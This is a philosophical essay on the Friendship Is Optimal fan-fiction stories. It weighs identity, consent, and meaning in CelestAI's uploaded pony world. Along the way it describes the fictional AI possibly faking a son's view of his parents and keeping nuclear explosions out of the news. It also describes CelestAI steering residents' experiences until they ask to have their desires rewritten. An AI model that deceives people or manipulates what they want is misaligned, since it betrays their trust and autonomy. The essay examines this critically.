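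His parents are harder for him. When CelestAI lets him listen to them, he decides that she has faked the conversation, partly because they seem out of character. TV Tropes points out that this is a weak reason, since she could simulate exactly how they would act. A perfect performance by CelestAI would sound the same through a PonyPad as two uploaded minds with his parents' memories, but only the uploaded minds would miss him. Even if they were uploaded minds, he would have to decide whether they were the people who brought him up, and he seems to prefer not to.

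### The dead whom CelestAI never scanned

In *Always Say No*, CelestAI also partly brings back several people who have died. According to TV Tropes, she presumably builds a new pony from what she has learned about the dead person and the memories of those who knew them well. The page leaves open whether she is telling the living a comforting lie or they are choosing to believe one. In the Horizonverse, she similarly offers Silver Star a copy of his father that nobody could tell from the original.

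Gubrud would deny that these ponies are the original people. Moravec's surgical procedure can't be applied to them, because there are no neurons to work on. They are not even copies in the ordinary sense, because CelestAI never had the original in front of her. They are more like portraits painted from other people's descriptions. Psychological continuity offers the best argument that the original people survive, but it is harder to defend here than for any ordinary upload.

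A father might take his son fishing every summer and privately hate it. The son remembers him smiling in the boat. After the father dies, CelestAI builds a pony from the son's memories, and the pony loves fishing. Nobody who knew the father can spot the mistake, because he never told anyone. A pony built this way has only what the dead man showed other people. CelestAI can guess some of the rest, but when she guesses wrong, the mourners will often prefer her guess to the truth.

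Real memories also need the right sort of cause. A man remembers his wedding because he was there, but the recreated father "remembers" his because CelestAI worked out from his widow's memories how it must have looked to him. Skyros comes close to this problem in the last chapter of *Friendship is Optimal: Veritas Vos Liberabit*, where Mistral, formerly Ryan, notices that Equestrians say "zeppelin" although Equestria never had a Count Zeppelin. The word came from outside Equestria, much as the father's memories came from his widow.

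Parfit allowed psychological continuity to have many kinds of cause, and some information does pass from the dead man to the pony through his widow, so someone who accepts Parfit's view needn't call the pony a complete stranger. But Parfit's standard requires at least half the psychological connections that normally hold from one day to the next. It is hard to believe that enough gets through to meet it, because most of what a person thinks in a day is never said aloud. If CelestAI could get every detail right, the case would be much closer, but she would still have to know that she had, and only the dead man could have told her.

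Ryan's late wife Amy also returns, as the unicorn Crystal Seed. The last chapter mostly assumes she is still Amy. Mistral thinks of her as having moved from human to pony to something stranger, which is only true if she is the woman he married. One reader, pja, thought Skyros had missed an opportunity and suggested that Ryan be horrified at the idea of resurrecting her and refuse, so that the story could explore what death means once minds can be digital. That version would have made Ryan ask whether CelestAI could give him Amy at all before he let CelestAI use her to get him into Equestria. Another reader, thinking about what the plot needed, felt that leaving her dead wasn't really an option.

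### The changes that come with the body

Even in an ordinary upload, the pony who wakes isn't an exact copy. Greg wakes with instincts for flying that he didn't have before the upload.

Most of these changes seem too small to end anyone's life. People relearn how to walk after a stroke, and we still consider them the same people. New attractions are a deeper change, but most people acquire them at puberty, and we don't say that the child has died. But puberty takes years and nobody designs it, whereas CelestAI designs her changes and makes them between one moment of consciousness and the next.

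CelestAI seems to keep her changes to people's minds fairly small. According to the TV Tropes page on *Friendship Is Optimal*, Equestria differs from the cartoon in a few places partly so that she can alter people's minds less. For someone like Parfit, this counts in her favour because it preserves more of the psychological connections to the person who was scanned. For Gubrud it makes no difference, because that person did not survive the scan.

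Hauskeller would be more worried than either of them, because he thinks the whole body contributes to a person's mental life, not just the brain. If he is right, a woman who wakes with hooves and a tail has lost part of her mind along with her hands, and she won't regain it however well she controls the hooves. But people who lose the use of their limbs usually remain recognizably themselves, which suggests the body matters less than he thinks.

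The changes are a bigger problem for the argument about the surgeon. Step 4 was that the scan produces the same machine as a perfect replacement of every neuron would. This is false, because CelestAI edits the result before anybody wakes.

### Readers who believe in continuity

In an April 2016 post about *Friendship Is Optimal*, a poster on the Eldraeverse forum made fun of "the wibbling in the comments from people who believe in continuity identity", without arguing against their view. The poster seems to mean readers who think a person survives only if something, perhaps the living brain or the stream of consciousness, continues without a break.

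Believers in continuity can reasonably agree that the pony is happy, remembers being human, and sincerely believes it has survived, and still deny that the person who went into the Experience center is there to enjoy any of this. The case of the surviving original gives them good grounds. The poster defends CelestAI by arguing that most humans in the story continue as minds "recognizably descended from their previous iterations". Believers in continuity could accept that too, because a mind can be descended from a person who did not survive.

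The usual answer to people who think the scan kills the person is that consciousness is interrupted all the time. A commenter at Conscious Entities who had been under general anaesthetic for broken bones reported that no time passed for him, and he didn't conclude that someone else had woken up. This is a problem for those who think survival depends on an unbroken stream of consciousness, but not for those who think it depends on the living brain, because an anaesthetized brain is still alive and in the same skull. The second group still has to explain why that particular tissue matters, and to answer Kurzweil's thought experiment in which artificial neurons gradually replace the biological ones.

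Another commenter thought people should instead ask what uploading would let them become. The man with the broken bones replied that he would be "pretty miffed" if he spent his savings on a virtual heaven and woke up to find he still had to go to work. He said it wouldn't console him to hear that a version of him was happy on a server.

### What an author can decide

An author can settle much of this just by writing it down. Defoloce could say that the scan misses nothing, or that it loses a tenth of everyone's childhood. Skyros could say that CelestAI had a recording of Amy's brain all along. Any of them could give people souls. Chatoyance did something like this in her Conversion Bureau stories, where ponies have souls and humans don't. If an Optimalverse author wrote that the soul follows the scan into the computer, emigrants in that story would survive, and Gubrud would be wrong about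 that world.

If a story has no souls or anything like them, its author could describe every neuron and every memory, and two careful readers could agree about everything that happened but still disagree about whether Síofra survived the scan. A scene told from the pony's point of view wouldn't settle the question, because a survivor and a perfect copy would have the same thoughts in it. If the pony announced that she wasn't really Síofra, that would only be her opinion. An author who calls her by the same name before and after the scan takes a side without giving a reason.

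Mistral still sometimes thinks about the troubling things he has noticed in Equestria, but he finds this increasingly hard. They now feel like the worries he had as a human about living in a simulation. He tells Luna that he wouldn't be himself if philosophical worries left him completely unmoved. He may be right, but a copy of Ryan Szilard would have said the same thing and would probably have stopped worrying at about the same time.

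## Is life inside a shard real, shared and one's own?

Síofra does emigrate, and in chapter 10 of *Caelum Est Conterrens* she wakes in the castle at Canterlot, Equestria's capital, as a mare named Lavender Rhapsody. A stallion called Thunder Steed hugs her and says his world is complete. Limeade, a castle maid who is already a dear friend, wipes away a tear. Lunch and dinner are the most intense experiences of Lavender's life, Thunder kisses her for the first time, and CelestAI sings her to sleep.

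Even if Lavender really is Síofra, she may have made a bad bargain. CelestAI presumably created her suitor and best friend to suit her, reads her every thought, and adjusted her mind before she opened her eyes.

### How CelestAI builds a shard

CelestAI keeps only the part of Lavender's scanned brain pattern that makes her an individual. The rest is the same in every human, so she discards it and runs the individual part on an improved version, which Chatoyance calls Human.OS. CelestAI also repairs forty-six years of damage. Síofra lost half her sense of smell as a child when she crashed her bicycle down a flight of stairs, and as Lavender she has it back. Her meals are overwhelming because she tastes them as a small child would.

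The scenery doesn't have to obey ordinary geometry. David lives high up, but according to the TV Tropes page on *Friendship Is Optimal* he gets there from ground level by a few stairs and a flat hallway. CelestAI also keeps a copy of all human art, so residents of a fairy-tale kingdom can presumably watch films.

Time is harder to arrange, because the residents of a sped-up shard wait longer for everyone else. If Lavender's shard ran ten times as fast as Berlin, where she used to live, and a friend there took a minute to answer, she would wait ten minutes. Anyone who wants company from outside their shard has to live at roughly the same speed as the people outside. By the end of Iceman's story, nobody is left on Earth to wait for, and CelestAI runs all the shards many times faster than real time.

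CelestAI bases how hard life is on what the resident values. Lavender can gallop at once because, as CelestAI explains, she "would not value having to learn to walk". David has to work for his magic, and one puzzle's solution refers to the Konami Code, a button sequence that unlocks cheats in old video games. Chatoyance has CelestAI constantly monitor every pony's thoughts, so the AI could make a puzzle easier before anyone gave up on it.

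### Nozick's experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick described something similar in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), an experience machine that can give you any experience you like. You float in a tank with electrodes on your brain and believe that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Every couple of years you come out briefly to choose what happens next. Nozick thought we would have good reasons to refuse, even though life in the tank would feel wonderful. We want to do things, not just feel as if we were. We want to be a certain kind of person, and somebody floating in a tank isn't brave or kind or much of anything else. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

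A shard does much better than Nozick's tank on doing things and on being someone. If Lavender writes a novel, the novel exists, and Limeade can read it and may find it boring. If Lavender is kind to Limeade, Limeade benefits, whereas a friend you make in the tank doesn't exist. Nozick lets other people plug in too, but their experiences are private, while the residents of a shard can affect one another. Emigrants also know where they are, while people in the tank forget that they got into it.

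The wish for a deeper reality is harder to satisfy. In the last chapter of *Veritas Vos Liberabit*, Mistral prepares to sail off in his airship and spend years discovering what CelestAI has put in foreign lands for people to find. Princess Luna raises the problem with him, saying that the words he uses come from a vanished world and that Crystal Seed would call all the knowledge he is looking for "hollow".

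Mistral can reply that he will meet zebras and griffons, and that if they have minds, what he learns about them is true of somebody. A geologist would have a weaker case, since no rock in Equestria is older than the game. Crystal avoids the problem by studying the computation that Equestria runs on, which may be the only research subject there that CelestAI didn't invent for the researcher.

### Friends made to order

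The comparison with Nozick's tank depends on ponies like Limeade having minds. Iceman says CelestAI values them as she values humans, and Chatoyance calls them "equal in every respect to those who had emigrated". Chatoyance also makes them the majority, though her figures don't fit together very well. She writes in one paragraph that CelestAI holds over a hundred billion minds, and in the next that the shards hold over a hundred million human-level minds. If the larger figure is right, CelestAI would have created more than nine in ten of the minds even if all seven billion humans had emigrated.

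The poster on the Eldraeverse forum who thought the humans in *Friendship Is Optimal* had been absurdly lucky still objected that CelestAI "compiles sophonts instrumentally to satisfy the values of other sophonts". A sophont is any creature intelligent enough to count as a person. The poster also objected that CelestAI doesn't first check whether the values she is satisfying are sane or ethical.

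People sometimes have children for a purpose too. A couple may have a second baby so that the first will have somebody to play with, and love the baby no less for it. But they can't make sure that the baby will like the older child's games, while CelestAI can choose what the ponies she creates will like. If she made Thunder Steed for Lavender, she also made him a stallion who would want Lavender.

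The best answer to the forum objection is that created ponies get something in return. Chatoyance describes them as minds made to fulfil someone else's values, and CelestAI then fulfils their values too. If CelestAI counts Thunder equally, she has to care about him even if Lavender gets tired of him. Butterscotch's history offers some support for this. In the game, a bully picked on Butterscotch, which gave David somebody to defend. When CelestAI gave Butterscotch a mind, she removed the bullying from Butterscotch's past. She would have had less reason to do so if she valued Butterscotch only for David's sake.

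But equal treatment is easy when one designer chooses what both parties want. It would be hard only if a created pony and a human wanted incompatible things, and CelestAI can make that rare. Pear Blossom, who seems to be a created pony, comes closest to having a life that isn't about her husband. She and her brother had travelled to try to understand friendship, the airship was her idea, and the three of them argued about its size, its engines and whether to use one at all. But when she proposed the voyage, Mistral found that he wanted exactly the same thing.

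Iceman's rules don't resolve the complaint that CelestAI doesn't check people's values. If a resident enjoyed having somebody at his mercy, CelestAI could create a pony who wanted to be there. Valuing that pony equally would stop her from making it miserable, but not from creating it. It's hard to say whether creating the pony wrongs it, since it would otherwise never exist.

Companions this well matched may also harm the relationships people already had. Pja found in *Veritas Vos Liberabit* the frightening idea that the small differences in even a very good human marriage would, in Equestria, eventually drive the couple apart and towards created ponies. Ryan and Amy do end up apart, he with Pear and she with her research, but Amy's enlarged mind probably had as much to do with it as Pear did. In Chatoyance's version, far more shards hold groups of family and friends than hold one person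 alone. People who value staying together can also ask for that.

### What Greg could have checked

In *Always Say No*, CelestAI offers Greg a look at how his parents are doing inside Equestria. They are flirting, and he thinks that if this is eternity, he would rather have more people vomit on him and stab him. According to the TV Tropes page on *Friendship Is Optimal: Always Say No*, he rejects the scene as a fake, mainly because it is too much of a coincidence that his parents are talking about him just as he is listening.

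His reasoning is better than it looks, and there is a standard way to work it out:

odds that the scene is real, after watching = odds before watching × (chance of seeing this if it is real ÷ chance of seeing this if it is fake)

Suppose Greg's parents are awake for sixteen hours a day and spend one of them talking about him, their only child. If he looked in at a random waking moment, he would have a one in sixteen chance of hearing them talk about him. In a faked scene, they would be certain to do so. So if he first thought real and fake equally likely, he should now think fake sixteen times as likely as real.

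But CelestAI chose when to make the offer, so Greg didn't look in at random. She could have waited until his name came up, or asked his parents about him a moment earlier. In either case he would be as sure to come up in a real conversation as in a fake one, so the fraction becomes one and the mention isn't evidence either way.

Every other test fails in the same way. If Greg asks about something only his mother knows, CelestAI can answer because she has read his mother's brain. If he asks his father to do something surprising, she can work out exactly what his father would do. Other emigrants can vouch for his parents only through her machines, which Greg couldn't understand even if she let him look inside. She can produce a fake that passes any test as often as his real parents would, so he can't learn from a pass whether they are real.

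Greg could instead judge by CelestAI's record. She rarely lies outright, and she later creates the modified Luna so as not to deceive him with a puppet. If she has that scruple, she would probably show him his real parents, especially as they were available and, by her account, already asking about him every day. This is the best reason to think the scene was real, but readers have it and Greg doesn't, because the scene comes before he meets Luna. He also has some reason to distrust her, since he learns that she kept several nuclear explosions out of the news.

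Emigrating would let him hug his parents, but it wouldn't give him a better test, because CelestAI would supply the hug. Lavender is in the same position with Thunder Steed. David fell for Butterscotch before she had a mind. People on Earth can't prove that others have minds either, but nobody there has both the means and a motive to fake them all. Residents of a shard have to trust that it differs from Nozick's tank.

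### Asking to be changed

At bedtime on her first day, Lavender realizes that she can't remember agreeing to emigrate. She remembers walking past the plastic statue of Pinkie Pie, another character from the cartoon, outside the Experience center, and faintly remembers something about having no money. CelestAI explains that the brain has no time to store the last few minutes, and assures Lavender that she stated her wish "in a clear and firm voice" and was very brave. Lavender's new life depends on her consent, which she knows about only because CelestAI told her.

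Lavender's feelings have changed too. She finds it odd that she doesn't mind CelestAI reading her thoughts, and she is ashamed of having made such a fuss about emigrating. She might simply be relieved, since a happy day in a healthy body would change most people's minds about a decision they had dreaded. But CelestAI has already said she took care of any discomfort with the new body "before I awakened you", and Lavender can't tell where those adjustments stopped.

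CelestAI has to ask before she makes any later change directly to a person's mind, but she can influence it through experiences without asking. If she thinks somebody would be more satisfied with a different desire, she can arrange experiences that make them want it and wait for them to ask for the change, as she did with Lars.

In her defence, all desires have causes. A woman who takes up running because a friend dragged her along doesn't usually decide years later that the desire to run isn't really hers. People are also poor judges of what they will come to love. Few fifteen-year-olds would choose to become keen gardeners at fifty, but nobody thinks those who do are victims.

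The friend could easily have failed, though, and the woman would still not be running. CelestAI knows an uploaded mind completely and has unlimited time, so a resident's reluctance affects only how long it takes her to persuade them. By the time Lars asked to enjoy being a pony, she had largely shaped what he wanted. Asking him afterwards whether he is glad would be useless, because he had asked to be changed so that he would be glad.

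Skyros shows CelestAI influencing somebody in a way that is easier to accept. After CelestAI expanded Crystal Seed's working memory, Crystal was going to ask for more. CelestAI warned her about overfitting, which means building an elaborate theory to match accidents in the evidence when a simple one would do. A mind that can hold more details is more tempted to do this. Crystal agreed to wait until she found a way to avoid the error. As a researcher, she could check the argument herself, but Lars had no way to check a month of misery like that.

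Mistral considered having CelestAI replace his memories of human life with equivalent pony ones, but decided this was probably unnecessary. His old world already seems empty to him, and he no longer enjoys thinking about its details. He chose to keep his memories, but living in Equestria is making him lose much of his interest in them without anyone having to ask.

### Hundreds of millions of years

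Lavender also learns that ponies have children. CelestAI promises her foals who will be complete new beings, and grandfoals someday if she wants them. The offer is lovely, but it can't go on for everybody. A population that doubled only once every million years would multiply by about 2^300 in 300 million years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Since nobody gets pregnant without wanting to, either nearly all ponies lose interest in having more children on their own, or CelestAI has to make them lose it.

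The philosopher Bernard Williams thought endless life had a more basic problem. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) discusses a woman in a play by Karel Čapek who has been forty-two for three hundred years and is bored with everything. Williams argued that if her character stays the same, everything that could interest her will eventually have happened to her. If her character changes enough to keep her interested, it isn't clear why she should look forward now to what somebody so different will enjoy.

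Iceman's answer is that CelestAI can remove boredom on request, and few people tire of Equestria. This may be the least satisfying answer, because boredom helps people notice when they have had enough of something. Without it, Lars could drink and have sex for a hundred million years and never wonder whether to try anything else.

Chatoyance describes emigrants who have chosen to be born as foals, "in all manner of variation", usually because they had bad childhoods. Lavender worries that she might give birth to a grown human mind, but CelestAI laughs and promises that this won't happen to her. Chatoyance presents rebirth as a repair for one unhappy life, but anybody who had run out of new things could presumably do it repeatedly. A foal with no memory of earlier lives would find everything new, but the emigrant would lose whatever they had learned and everyone they had loved, and on some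 views of identity would cease to exist. An emigrant who kept the memories would lose less but wouldn't get much of a childhood.

Crystal Seed grows instead. She teleports everywhere, makes tea in under five seconds, and is working on problems that Mistral can follow only in part. She won't run out of things to do. But she can now be friends only with minds of similar capacity, many of them in other shards. She isn't lonely, because her arrival prompted two of her friends, Sunspot and Flare, to enlarge their own minds, but she has given up nearly everyone who knew her before.

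Somebody who does neither will change too. If an ordinary mind has room for about a century of memories, after a million years it has kept about one ten-thousandth of its memories. Such a pony might enjoy rereading a favourite novel every few centuries with real suspense. Forgetting this much isn't very different from starting over as a foal, except that it happens gradually and nobody has to decide on it. Equestria also eventually grows too large for an unmodified mind to comprehend.

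Optimalverse authors tend to cover these ages in a few pages. Skyros wrote in a note after the last chapter that many of the stories end with an "alienating long-term zoomout". He had meant to write one but couldn't think of anything new to add.

### Effort and danger

Greg refused to upload for years because he thought Equestria was a bubble where nothing he did would matter. His first days there partly support this view. He survived on Earth by never giving up, but the first thing he learns in Equestria is that he flies properly only when he stops trying and lets the instincts CelestAI gave him take over.

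Other residents have to work harder. Mistral expects to need years of practice before he can fly as well as Cherry in a high wind. Raising money for the airship and persuading other ponies to join the crew both took a long time. He enjoyed the persuading, which surprised him because he had never thought of himself as sociable. This seems unlike Nozick's tank, where success is part of the program. But nobody's life depended on the airship, and Mistral reflects that being swept off the dock by a gust wouldn't be a great problem for him, because he has wings.

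Players of ordinary games already know this kind of danger. Genjen, who commented on early chapters by Chatoyance, once had a friend leave the keyboard while their character stood near where a giant ogre appears, and had to keep luring the ogre away. No person was at risk, but Genjen enjoyed the rescue enough to want a PonyPad without a pause button. For Genjen, Equestria would have plenty of danger. That kind of danger wouldn't satisfy Greg. He carried Lydia past the feral dogs because she would otherwise have died, whereas in Equestria she would have woken up in hospital.

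He might find more to do among the bereaved. Ponies can still suffer mentally, and most newcomers have probably lost somebody who never uploaded. CelestAI can offer them a copy of the dead person or, if they ask, alter their grief, but some will want neither. A man who spent years with the last people on Earth would be good company for them, and they wouldn't be in any danger.

Equestria also has losses that nobody arranges to reverse. When Mistral says goodbye to Crystal Seed, both are healthy and can expect to live for ages, but he knows this is probably their last meeting. The goodbye makes him sad in a way he hadn't expected in Equestria. He could stay friends with her by enlarging his mind, but he decides not to.
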